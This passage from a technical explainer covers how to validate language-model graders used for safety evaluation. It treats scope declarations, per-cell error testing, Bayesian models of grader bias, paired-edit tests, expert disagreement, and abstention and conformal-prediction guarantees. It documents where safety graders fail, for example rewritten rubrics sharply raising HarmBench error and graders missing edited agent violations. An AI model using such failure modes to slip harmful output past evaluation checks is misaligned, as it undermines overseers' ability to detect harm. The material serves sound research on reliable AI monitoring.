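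A declaration will therefore need both kinds of entry, and it should mark each as checked by a program or by a person. The AIM-NASH statement contains both. Software can confirm which scanner produced a slide, but it can't easily verify that the pathologist took "an active role" rather than just accepting every score.

Developers also have an incentive to draw the limits where the results look best. The OECD framework notes that a narrower domain generally improves measured performance. If Grader H's developer removed weapons from the declared range, the grader's overall sensitivity would rise from 87% to 91% without any change to the grader. That would be honest, since the declaration would show that weapons are no longer covered. Removing the individual requests on which the grader did worst would be misleading, because part of the improvement would be luck. The FDA's procedure offers some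 protection, because the company has to write its plan before the test and report any departures from it. Testing the grader on newly labeled requests from inside the narrower limits would be a stronger check.

### Do people fill in such documents and follow them?

The evidence on whether developers fill in such fields comes from model cards in general, not from graders' declarations. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) examined Hugging Face, a large public repository of models, as of July 2022. Only 39.6% of its 55,280 models had a card. In a random sample of 378 cards, 52.4% had an "Intended Use" section, and 31% had an empty one. If both figures are shares of all the sampled cards, as they appear to be, more than half of these sections contained only a heading.

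Later studies found higher rates, but in different samples. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found out-of-scope uses in roughly 60% of 100 varied cards. *Learning From the Best* (2026) searched 18 cards of popular models by keyword and found text on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12. Popular models probably have better documentation than most, so these figures don't show that practice has improved.

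Writing the declaration may be as much of an obstacle as the effort it takes. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 model cards, cites a Hugging Face study in which the company's users found the sections on limitations and uses the hardest to write. The paper also found disclaimers, such as "not intended for production", in 89% of the completed limitations sections among the top 100 cards. Such a disclaimer may protect the developer, but it doesn't help a user decide whether the model suits a particular input.

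*Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a tool that gives each evaluation report a completeness score, so that developers can see missing fields before they publish. Such a score would reveal an empty field in a declaration, but not an entry that is too vague, such as "English chat", or an error rate measured on the wrong sample.

All these figures describe what developers wrote and don't measure whether users followed it. The little evidence on users' compliance is discouraging. Chehbouni and colleagues report that researchers often assume earlier studies have validated a grader and apply it to new tasks without checking it again. Researchers who used Perspective API also often departed from the guidance on thresholds.

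## How can the limits of a grader's range be found before it is used?

The developer of Grader H tested it on 1,200 labelled replies and reported the results by topic and by judged model, but not for each combination of the two. The declaration therefore doesn't show how well the grader detects harmful weapons advice from model C. A more thorough test checks each combination of topic and model.

### A cell-by-cell test

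The test has five steps:

1. Choose the dimensions along which the material will vary in use, such as judged model, elicitation method and topic.
2. Cross them, so that every combination of values becomes a cell.
3. Draw a random sample of outputs from each cell, and have people label it without seeing the grader's verdicts.
4. Estimate the grader's error rate in each cell, with a confidence interval.
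5. Admit a cell to the range only if its whole interval meets a standard written down before the test.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, crossed two dimensions by writing mental-health prompts at three levels of clinical severity and three levels of directness. Other researchers report only totals for each dimension. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, gives the agreement between its grader and people by harm category (kappa from 0.56 to 0.71) and by language (0.63 to 0.69). Readers can't tell from these figures how well the grader agrees with people on political manipulation in Tamil. An overall pass can also hide a weak category. In a 485-item test in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), the results met both overall standards, yet alignment was only 0.377 in one category, following precise instructions.

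The number of labels depends on the standard. If a grader's true error rate in a cell is $p$, the chance that it makes no errors on $n$ random items is $(1-p)^n$. A clean result rules out, at 95% confidence, any error rate for which that chance is below 5%. To support a limit of $p$, the developer therefore needs

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

labels, which comes to 59 for a limit of 5% and 299 for a limit of 1%. Each error in the sample raises the number.

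| Errors in the sample | Labels needed to support at most 5% | Labels needed to support at most 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

Four judged models, five elicitation methods and six topics make 120 cells. Testing all of them takes at least 7,080 labels at the 5% standard and 35,880 at the 1% standard. Even the smaller total is more than the 6,642 labels in the "Coin Flip" audit. These totals count misses and false alarms together. Setting separate limits for each at the 5% standard would require 59 harmful and 59 harmless replies per cell, or 14,160 in all. The harmful replies may be hard to find. If 5% of the replies in a cell are harmful, people would have to label about 1,180 random replies to find 59.

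A grader with a true error rate of 2% gets through 59 items without a mistake only 30% of the time, so this plan would reject many good cells. If the true rate were 5% everywhere, about six of the 120 cells would still pass by luck. Keeping the chance of one or more such passes below 5% takes 152 clean labels per cell, or 18,240 in total. The formula assumes independent items, and 59 replies to the same three requests provide much less evidence than replies to 59 different requests.

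The standard should depend on the decision that the verdicts will inform. Grader H misses at least 6% of harmful replies on every topic, so it would fail a 5% limit on misses, but it may still be good enough for choosing what people should review. A narrower range also needs far fewer labels to test. Two models, two elicitation methods and three topics make only 12 cells, which need 708 labels at the looser standard.

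### Sharing evidence between cells

Developers who need a wide range but can't collect thousands of labels have to use evidence from one cell to help estimate the error rates of others, which statisticians call pooling. The simplest method is to assume that the effects of model, elicitation method and topic add together. For the example above, this means estimating 13 numbers (a baseline, three for the models, four for the elicitation methods and five for the topics) instead of a separate error rate for each of the 120 cells.

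The saving comes from assuming that the other 107 numbers are zero, which means that if an attack makes the grader less reliable, it does so to the same degree for every model and topic. This assumption would be wrong if garbled text confused the grader mainly in replies about cyberattacks, where such text looks like code.

Partial pooling gives each cell its own estimate but pulls it towards the average of the others, most strongly where labels are scarce. It assumes that the cells are similar enough to treat as draws from one population. Suppose the other cells have an average error rate of 4% and together carry as much weight as 50 labels, two of them errors. A cell with 4 errors in 20 labels then gets an estimate of 6 in 70, or 8.6%, instead of 20%. This is an improvement if the four errors were bad luck, but it hides the problem if the grader really is weak in that cell. Pooled estimates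 are therefore better for deciding where to collect more labels than for admitting a cell that looks much worse than its neighbours.

### The UK AI Security Institute's model

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose a general method for estimating such effects, the Bayesian generalised linear model. It has the form

$$g(\mu) = \beta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{n} \beta_k X_k$$

where $\mu$ is the expected verdict or score. Each $X$ describes the grader or the item, for example whether a person or a program gave the verdict, or which model wrote the reply, and each $\beta$ measures how much that feature matters. The link function $g$ puts the outcome on a suitable scale. For yes-or-no verdicts, this is usually the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability of a flag. The analyst starts with loose assumptions about each $\beta$, which the data then narrow to a range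 of credible values. UK AISI favours the Bayesian approach because it avoids overcommitting to a single estimate when data are noisy or limited.

A grader effect is the general difference between the grader's verdicts and people's. An interaction is a change in that difference from one condition to another. A developer may be able to correct for a grader that is slightly too strict everywhere. But if the grader is far too strict on replies from one attack, a check on other replies doesn't cover that attack, and the grader's range has to exclude it.

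Suppose people and a grader both judge 200 replies to plain requests and 200 replies produced by an automated attack.

| Replies | Flagged by people | Flagged by the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 20% | 24% |
| Automated attack | 30% | 60% |

Let $G$ be 1 for the grader's verdicts and 0 for people's, and let $A$ be 1 for the attack and 0 for plain requests. The model is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 G + \beta_2 A + \beta_3 GA$$

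The grader effect on plain requests, $\beta_1$, is 0.23, so the grader's odds of flagging a reply are 1.26 times people's. If that ratio also held for the attack, the grader would flag 35% of the attack's replies. It flags 60%, and the interaction $\beta_3$, at 1.02, accounts for the excess. If we treat all the verdicts as independent, the 95% interval for $\beta_3$ runs from about 0.39 to 1.65. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the excess, and the developer should exclude the attack from the grader's range.

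The grader hasn't yet been shown to be equivalent to people on the plain requests either. The interval for $\beta_1$ runs from −0.24 to 0.71, which includes zero but also differences large enough to matter. Dubois and colleagues suggest choosing a band of negligible differences, commonly −0.18 to 0.18 in log-odds, and calling the grader equivalent to people only if the whole interval lies inside it. At a flag rate of 20%, getting an interval narrow enough to fit would take about 1,500 replies, or fewer if the grader and people mostly agree on individual replies.

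Equal flag rates are also weak evidence of accuracy. If a grader misses 20 harmful replies and flags 20 harmless ones, the errors cancel out and the model shows no grader effect. The developer can avoid this by fitting the model separately to the replies people called harmful and the ones they called harmless.

The method can also help explain poor agreement. In one example, Dubois and colleagues find that agreement between people and automated graders is below chance. It rises substantially once they adjust for each grader's leniency, so most of the disagreement came from consistent differences in leniency rather than noise. All their examples use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method well but don't show how common interactions are.

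### An interaction in real data

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study by the American research organisation RAND, compared scores from language-model graders with human scores on four benchmarks, using several ways of writing the prompt. The results contain a large interaction. The table gives the average error of GPT-4.1 as a grader, where 0 is a perfect match with the reference scores and 1 is the largest possible error.

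| Material | Original rubric | Rubric rewritten by a language model | Automatically optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.134 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Biology answers | 0.120 | 0.129 | 0.122 |
| DNA-ordering tasks by AI agents | 0.038 | 0.133 | 0.188 |
| HarmBench replies | 0.098 | 0.436 | 0.469 |

The rewritten rubric more than quadrupled the error on HarmBench, but a developer who tested it only on essays and biology answers would have found nothing wrong. The choice of model also mattered, since automatic optimisation with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave an error of only 0.116 on HarmBench. A developer who tested the prompt, the model and the material one at a time would have missed these combinations.

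The original rubric generally did best. With it, GPT-4.1 was significantly closer to the expert scores on essays than three administrative assistants were. On biology answers, it did about as well as three research assistants without advanced biology training. But these averages don't separate missed harm from false alarms, and the HarmBench reference score is the number of people, out of three, who called a reply harmful. Dev and colleagues advise benchmark developers to check their graders against domain experts before deployment.

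### Paired edits

Comparing cells shows where a grader fails, but the texts in two cells usually differ in many ways. A paired edit changes one thing in a text so that the grader's verdicts before and after can be compared. A valid grader should keep its verdict when the edit leaves the construct unchanged, and change it when a small edit changes the construct. For example, a fraud grader should keep its verdict when a working scam script is turned into a bulleted list, but change it when the script's key lines are replaced with advice on recognising the scam.

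Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, turn these two requirements into a pair of measures. If $J(x)$ is the grader's verdict on text $x$, and $T$ is an edit, then

$$S = \Pr[J(x) = J(Tx)] \quad \text{for edits that preserve the construct}$$

$$R = \Pr[J(x) \neq J(Tx)] \quad \text{for edits that change it}$$

Both $S$ and $R$ should be close to 1. Neither is informative alone, because a grader that passes everything gets a perfect $S$, and one that changes its verdict after every edit gets a perfect $R$.

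Their August 2026 study tested seven graders on whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Three people labelled all 478 edited pairs without knowing what each edit was meant to do. The researchers kept only the edits whose intended effect a majority confirmed, which left 246 of 288 construct-changing edits and 96 of 190 neutral ones. They asked each grader for a score and set the cut-off themselves, so that each grader's verdict stayed the same on at least 90% of the neutral edits. On average, $S$ was 0.945 and $R$ was only 0.319. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest $R$, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest, at 0.093.

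| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" to "all") | Yes | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to another domain | Yes | 44.5% |
| Remove a condition | Yes | 37.9% |
| Restate one observation as a general fact | Yes | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Yes | 29.9% |
| Add an intensifier | Yes | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge | Yes | 21.0% |
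| Reorder clauses | No | 8.4% |
| Change the register | No | 5.3% |
| Change the format | No | 2.9% |

A developer who tested only for stability would have approved all seven graders. Developers shouldn't apply these numbers to safety graders, because overclaiming is often a matter of degree, and adding usable instructions to a refusal is a much bigger change than deleting "may". People also have to check the edits. The researchers had to drop two supposedly neutral kinds, padding and elaboration, because the labellers couldn't agree whether the added words changed the claim.

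*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes RAND software that tests graders for the second requirement. RAND released it six months before Chen and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had measured this requirement for graders. The software rewrites replies to reverse the correct verdict, and also reformats, paraphrases, lengthens and shortens them. Dev, Sloan and colleagues tried it on four graders, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On replies rewritten to reverse the verdict, the graders were right 63% of the time on average for HarmBench and 50% for FORTRESS, a test of national-security misuse.

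Those figures are very uncertain because the researchers used only 10 to 16 items per benchmark. If a grader gets five of ten items right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 24% to 76%. Formatting also explains only part of the graders' failures on HarmBench, since they scored 50–62% on replies with altered spacing or indentation but only 68% on exact copies.

The same software edits records of AI agents' actions to insert violations. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of 16, and the other three graders caught 14 each. People had to correct 14 of the 16 edited records before the test, so an unreviewed set of automatic edits would have been a poor standard.

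A developer can look for a grader's language limits by having it grade the same replies before and after translation. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), GPT-4o graded replies in lower-resource languages and then machine translations of those replies into English. The share it called harmful rose from 49.3% to 58.7% in one comparison and from 48.7% to 51.3% in another. After correction for multiple tests, the shift remained significant for requests in Igbo and Swahili. The pairs had no human labels, so the test can't establish which verdicts were right, and the translations may have changed the meaning. The shift is still a reason to leave both languages out of the grader's range until people have labelled replies in them.

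### When the experts disagree

All these tests assume that the reference labels are correct. If the labels misstate what the policy's owner intended on 10% of items, even a perfect grader would match all 59 labels in a cell only 0.2% of the time. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of language models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of items in BeaverTails, a set of safety-labelled chatbot replies, and argues that people would probably disagree more.

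More labels don't help if raters disagree systematically. Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies on eight factors. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that reflects real differences between replies, was between 0.09 and 0.30. Researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that each had a coherent approach, with one putting safety first, one trying to keep the person engaged, and one emphasising cultural context. An average of their ratings may not match any of these approaches.

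Expert agreement isn't always so poor, even on suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated chatbot conversations using categories such as "best practice" and "high potential for harm". When the researchers added GPT-4o as another rater, reliability was 0.76, within 0.01 of the figure for clinicians alone. The two studies used different statistics and materials, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of the rubric. But it is a good reason to test whether people can apply a criterion consistently before testing a grader on it. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which examined replies to users with symptoms of psychosis, the researchers confirmed that human raters agreed substantially before building a consensus set for checking graders.

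If a grader agrees with clinicians as well as they agree with each other, that supports the claim that it can stand in for one more clinician. But it doesn't show that the grader is right, and it can hide serious conflicts. In the suicide-risk study, the most common kind of disagreement, about 46 of 232 cases, was between a GPT-4o rating of high potential for harm and a clinician's rating of best practice.

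A developer can instead certify the grader only on items where the experts agree. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of AI counsellors, compared its grader with each of two experts and with the items that both experts called harmful. Agreement was 78–87%, but kappa was only 0.33–0.39, which only weakly supports the paper's claim of strong alignment. Even a better result on consensus items would validate the grader only for clear cases, and in use it would also meet disputed cases that nobody has separated from the clear ones.

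In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) propose keeping raters' disagreement in the reference data. Raters mark every answer they consider reasonable instead of choosing one, and the developer compares the grader's ratings with the resulting distribution. On a set of online comments, the usual method of choosing the grader that best matches a single majority label could select one that performed 34% worse at filtering toxic text than the best available.

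That result depends on an assumption. The original raters had each chosen only one answer, so Guerdan and colleagues had to guess what share of those who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". When they assumed 20% or less, the usual method still picked the best grader. When they assumed 30%, it picked a grader that made the same filtering decisions as people on 55% of comments, compared with 84% for the best grader. Developers can avoid the guess by asking raters for all reasonable answers from the start.

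A distribution of opinions can't settle what a policy forbids. If the policy's owner can decide the disputed cases, the developer can revise the rule, have people relabel the items and certify the grader against the new version. Otherwise, the developer should state in the declaration whose judgment the labels represent and how much those people disagree in each cell. For replies about self-harm, the developer may have to certify the grader on a narrower question that experts agree on, perhaps whether the reply names a method, and leave the overall judgment to clinicians.

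## Can a grader be made to abstain when it is likely to be wrong?

Even within a range that has passed its tests, a grader will find some replies harder than others. If it can recognise the hard ones, it can leave them to a person or a stronger grader and give verdicts only on the rest. This approach is selective prediction. With $f(x)$ for the grader's verdict on item $x$, $c(x)$ for its confidence and $\lambda$ for a threshold, the rule is

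$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } c(x) \geq \lambda \\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A higher threshold lowers the acceptance rate and, if the confidence is informative, also lowers the error rate among the verdicts given.

C. K. Chow worked out the optimal version of this rule in 1957 and 1970 for machines that read printed characters. If an error carries a loss of 1 and an abstention a loss of $d$, the machine should abstain whenever the probability that its best answer is wrong exceeds $d$. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener (2010) analysed which combinations of error rate and acceptance rate are possible, and researchers now routinely compare systems by plotting one rate against the other.

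Chow's rule requires the true probability of an error, which a grader can only estimate. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, had a language model mark school science answers ten times each and accepted the result only if enough runs agreed. As they raised the required agreement from 55% to 95%, the acceptance rate fell from 98.2% to 85.6% and accuracy rose from 77.4% to 81.1%. By these figures, about half of the verdicts withheld by raising the threshold were correct. Users of this procedure also can't know in advance how accurate the grader will be at a given threshold.

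### A threshold with a guarantee

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, choose the threshold so that the accepted verdicts come with a guarantee. The user sets a tolerable rate of disagreement with people, $\alpha$, and the method aims for

$$\Pr[f(x) = y_{\text{human}} \mid c(x) \geq \lambda] \geq 1 - \alpha$$

where $y_{\text{human}}$ is the majority label. The user also sets $\delta$, the tolerable chance that an unlucky calibration set leads to a threshold that breaks this promise.

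The method tests thresholds in order from strictest to most lenient. At each one, it counts the calibration items on which the grader would give a verdict and the disagreements among them, then uses these counts to compute an upper confidence bound on the true disagreement rate. It stops at the first threshold whose bound exceeds $\alpha$ and keeps the previous threshold.

Suppose Grader H reports its confidence, and people have labelled 200 new replies. The developer sets both $\alpha$ and $\delta$ to 10%.

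| Threshold | Verdicts given | Disagreements | Observed rate | 90% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 0 | 0% | 5.6% |
| 0.90 | 80 | 3 | 3.8% | 8.2% |
| 0.80 | 120 | 7 | 5.8% | 9.6% |
| 0.70 | 150 | 12 | 8.0% | 11.6% |
| 0.60 | 180 | 21 | 11.7% | Not tested |
| None | 200 | 30 | 15.0% | Not tested |

The bound in the first row comes from the formula for a clean result in a cell-by-cell test, with 10% in place of 5%. Solving $(1-p)^{40} = 0.10$ gives 5.6%. The other bounds come from the same calculation with the binomial distribution. In the third row, for example, if the true rate were 9.6%, there would be a 10% chance of seven or fewer disagreements in 120 verdicts.

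The developer therefore sets the threshold at 0.80, and the grader gives a verdict on 60% of replies. Based on the observed rates alone, the developer would have chosen 0.70, where the true rate could well be above 10%. The fixed order of the tests also matters, because trying many thresholds and keeping whichever looked best would raise the chance of a lucky pass above 10%.

### Simulated annotators and cascades

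The quality of the grader's confidence estimates affects the acceptance rate but not the guarantee. Jung and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo overestimated its agreement with people, both in the probability it assigned to its verdict and in the confidence it stated when asked. They then prompted the model five times, each time with five example judgments from a different human annotator, and averaged the resulting probabilities. On a set of chatbot answers, this reduced the typical gap between GPT-4 Turbo's confidence and its accuracy from 0.217 to 0.095.

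Most of this gain seems to come from averaging over several varied prompts rather than from imitating real annotators, because the gap still fell to 0.113 when the researchers gave the examples random labels. This is convenient for developers who have only one label per item.

*Trust or Escalate* also arranges graders in a cascade. Mistral 7B judges first, GPT-3.5 Turbo judges the items on which Mistral abstains, and GPT-4 Turbo judges those on which both abstain. Each grader has its own threshold, calibrated on the items on which the earlier graders abstained. With three graders, the test for each threshold has a failure probability of at most $\delta/3$, so the chance that any threshold fails stays below $\delta$.

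The researchers tested this on pairs of summaries, where the grader had to pick the one people preferred. They aimed for 90% agreement, set $\delta$ to 10%, and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 500 items for calibration.

| Method | Acceptance rate | Runs that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo without abstention | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, taking its confidence at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% |
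| GPT-4 Turbo, threshold from the observed rate alone | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with tested thresholds | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The third method accepted almost as many items as the cascade but missed the target in more than half of the runs. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, the target was 85% agreement. The cascade met it in 91.0% of runs and accepted 63.2% of items, and GPT-4 Turbo made only 17.5% of the judgments.

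With five simulated annotators, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 Turbo once about every item. With one annotator, it cost about a third less than the GPT-4 Turbo baseline, and the acceptance rate was still 60.9%.

Human annotators also disagreed more about the items on which the cascade abstained. On average, 81.5% of them chose the majority answer on those items, compared with 90.2% on the others. Some abstentions may therefore reflect unclear criteria, which a stronger grader can't fix.

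A grader that lacks information can look for evidence before it abstains. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a grader that is unsure whether a factual answer is correct searches the web and judges again under a second threshold. The paper's guarantee holds for any pair of thresholds fixed in advance. The method instead searches for the best pair, so the paper also reports a stricter version that corrects for the search. A similar step might help safety graders with unfamiliar slang, since short explanations of new terms improved their verdicts in *Safety is Contextual*.

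### Split conformal prediction

A grader can also report every plausible answer instead of abstaining. Papadopoulos and colleagues (2002) and Vovk and colleagues (2005) developed split conformal prediction, which turns any grader's output into a range or set of answers with a known chance of containing the human grader's answer. For a grader that rates severity from 1 to 5, it works as follows.

1. For each of $n$ calibration items, compute a nonconformity score, which measures how far the grader was from the human rating. The simplest is $s_i = |\hat{y}_i - y_i|$, where $\hat{y}_i$ is the grader's rating and $y_i$ the human one.
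2. Sort the scores and take the $k$-th smallest as $\hat{q}$, with $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
3. For a new item with grader rating $\hat{y}$, report the interval from $\hat{y} - \hat{q}$ to $\hat{y} + \hat{q}$.

With 19 calibration items and $\alpha$ at 10%, $k$ is 18. If the 18th smallest difference is 1.2 and the grader rates a new reply 3.4, the interval runs from 2.2 to 4.6. If people give only whole-number ratings, the interval can shrink to 3–4 without losing any possible label.

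The coverage guarantee is

$$1 - \alpha \leq \Pr[y \in C(x)] \leq 1 - \alpha + \frac{1}{n+1}$$

where $C(x)$ is the interval for item $x$, and the upper limit assumes that no two scores are equal. The proof rests on exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration items and the new one could be shuffled without changing their joint distribution. The new item's score is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking. It lands among the first $k$ with probability at least $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$. The argument doesn't require a good grader, because a poor one simply gets wide intervals. It does fail if the new items differ systematically from the calibration items.

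For a harmful-or-harmless verdict, the score can be 1 minus the probability the grader gave the correct label. The reported set then contains every label whose score is at most $\hat{q}$. The grader can abstain when the set contains both labels. However, every two-label set counts as a success under the coverage guarantee. If half the items get both labels and overall coverage is exactly 90%, all the errors fall in the other half, where the grader is wrong 20% of the time. A user who needs to limit errors among the verdicts given should use a method designed for that, such as the threshold tests in *Trust or Escalate*.

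### Intervals for grader scores

*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared nine ways of building such intervals for ratings of summaries and written reasoning. The simple method above gives every item an interval of the same width, but several of these nine use the probabilities that the grader assigns to each possible rating, so an item gets a wider interval when those probabilities are split between ratings. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) likewise treats the width of the prediction set as a measure of how far to trust the grader on an individual item.

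The intervals were often too wide to be very useful. With GPT-4o mini as the grader and a 90% target, one standard method gave average widths of 1.15 for the consistency of summaries, 2.87 for their coherence and 3.53 for one of the reasoning sets, on a 1-to-5 scale where the widest possible interval is 4. Another method produced narrower intervals, but they contained the human rating only 69–79% of the time on the reasoning sets. Split conformal prediction guarantees at least 90% on average over random splits of the same data, however small the sample, so the shortfall suggests that the implementation departed from the procedure to which that guarantee applies.

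Liu (2026), in *Robust Conformal Consensus*, combines the intervals of several graders, giving more weight to those that have been more reliable. The weighted average has no guarantee of its own, so the method widens or narrows it using a further set of labelled items. (The paper's introduction to conformal prediction takes the $k$-th largest score, but its proof correctly uses the $k$-th smallest.)

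### SCOPE and pairwise verdicts

To reduce the effect of reply order on the grader's confidence, *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) asks the grader about each pair of replies in both orders and averages the two probabilities that it prefers a given reply. The uncertainty score is the binary entropy of that average. If a grader always favours whichever reply comes first, the average is near 50%, where the uncertainty score is highest.

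SCOPE then chooses the most permissive threshold at which

$$\text{errors} \leq \alpha \cdot \text{verdicts given} - 1$$

on the calibration set. In the example with Grader H, a threshold of 0.70 passes, because 12 errors are fewer than the 14 allowed, while 0.60 fails with 21 errors against 17. SCOPE would therefore accept 150 of the 200 replies, compared with 120 under the earlier method. The price is a weaker promise. SCOPE aims to keep the error rate at or below 10% on average over possible calibration sets, without limiting the chance that a particular calibration set leads to a worse rate.

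Even this weaker guarantee doesn't follow from exchangeability alone. The proof treats a new item as interchangeable with the calibration items even after the method has chosen a threshold to suit them. If a grader is wrong 12% of the time whatever its confidence, there is about a 28% chance that its ten most confident calibration verdicts will all be correct. In that case SCOPE starts accepting verdicts, and 12% of the new verdicts it accepts will be wrong, above the 10% target. This problem should be small when confidence separates right from wrong verdicts well, and the average error rate in the main experiments was 9.7–9.9%.

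In those experiments, the acceptance rate at a 10% target ranged from 25% for a 7-billion-parameter grader on one benchmark to 98% for a 32-billion-parameter grader on an easier one. About 200 labelled pairs were enough to reach most of the achievable acceptance rate. SCOPE accepted more pairs than a version of *Trust or Escalate* on the one benchmark where Badshah and colleagues compared them, but the two methods provide different guarantees, and the version they tested had only three confidence levels.

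### Shortlisting before deciding

In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (August 2026), Li, Zhou and colleagues consider a grader that must pick the best of 5, 10 or 20 replies. With so many options, the grader's confidence in its top choice becomes a poor guide to whether people agree with it. Their method first uses split conformal prediction to make a shortlist. The nonconformity score is the rank the grader gave to the reply people preferred. If that rank is 3 or better on enough calibration items, the shortlist is the grader's top three.

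The grader then picks one reply from the shortlist, but only if that reply's lead over the runner-up exceeds a threshold chosen as in *Trust or Escalate*. If the shortlist misses the preferred reply at most 10% of the time, and the choice within it is wrong at most 10% of the time, overall agreement should be at least $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$. This figure assumes exchangeability and also that the shortlist doesn't miss more often when one reply has a clear lead. Li and colleagues support the second assumption with experiments but don't prove it.

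With ten replies to choose from, the strongest grader tested agreed with people on 54–60% of items when it couldn't abstain. With the two-stage method, it gave verdicts on 64–72% of items and reached the 81% target in 95–97% of runs, compared with 72–79% of runs for a single threshold.

The advantage may be overstated. If the order of the thresholds is fixed in advance, the guarantee of the testing procedure in *Trust or Escalate* holds even when the grader's confidence is unreliable, although the procedure then accepts fewer items. Yet in some settings with a weaker grader, the single-threshold version averaged 77% agreement or less, which suggests that its implementation differed from that procedure. Shortlisting would also add little to an ordinary harmful-or-harmless verdict. It might be more useful to a grader that must decide which of 57 rules a reply breaks, but nobody appears to have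 tested that.

### What the guarantees leave out

All these guarantees are averages over inputs, and the errors may be concentrated in one subgroup. Suppose 10 of the 120 replies that Grader H judges at the 0.80 threshold are harmful, and all seven disagreements are harmful replies it passed. The grader would then meet its 10% limit on disagreement while missing 70% of the harmful replies.

The developer can avoid this by calibrating on the harmful replies separately. If the developer sets the threshold for flagging at the lowest harm score among 19 randomly chosen harmful replies, the grader will miss 5% of harmful replies on average, or slightly fewer if scores are tied. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is no higher than 5%, the developer again needs 59 harmful replies for each topic or language.

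*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to false alarms in phishing detection. The method limits the share of legitimate emails that trigger an intervention, regardless of what share of all emails are phishing, but it does not limit the share of phishing emails missed. With Claude Sonnet 4, the false positive rate fell from 4.0% to 0.8%, but the share of phishing emails caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%.

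The guarantees also concern agreement with the human labellers, who may be wrong. When *SCOPE* randomly flipped 10% of the calibration labels, the true error rate stayed below the target, but the acceptance rate fell to between 1% and 20%. Random mistakes thus made the method more cautious, but systematic ones wouldn't. If the labellers and the grader consistently overlook the same kind of harm, their shared mistake will count as a success in the calibration.

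Finally, detecting unfamiliar inputs needs separate tests, because a grader's confidence does not reliably show whether an input is within its range. A grader may be unsure about a borderline reply of a kind its developer tested, yet confident about garbled text it has never seen. In one of the *SCOPE* experiments, a grader using a threshold set on an easier benchmark gave verdicts on 98% of a harder one, and 19% of those verdicts were wrong.

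Abstention can also distort comparisons. If a grader abstains mostly on one model's harmful replies, the verdicts it does give will make that model look safer than it is. Anyone reporting a rate of harm has to include human labels for the items on which the grader abstained, or at least for a random sample of them.

### Tests on safety verdicts

*Trust or Escalate* and the two studies of intervals used general data on summaries, chatbot answers and reasoning, and did not test safety verdicts separately. One of the four datasets in the shortlisting study, HH-RLHF, includes preferences about harmlessness, but the results combine these with preferences about helpfulness.

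Badshah and colleagues ran SCOPE on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of paired replies labelled for safety. At a 10% error target, the two graders they tested accepted only 14% and 20% of the pairs. Their error rates averaged 9.5% and 9.4%, but the standard deviations across random splits of the data were 3.9 and 3.1 percentage points, so a single calibration could easily exceed the target. The graders also had to choose between two replies, whereas most safety graders decide whether a single reply is harmful.

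*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test. Its method limits the share of harmful replies that escape human review. A person reviews every reply whose safety score is below a threshold and spot-checks a random sample of the rest. The threshold rises sharply when a spot check finds a harmful reply, and falls slightly with each harmful reply found below it. With a 5% spot-check rate and a 10% limit on missed harmful replies, one harmful reply found above the threshold raises it as much as 170 found below would lower it.

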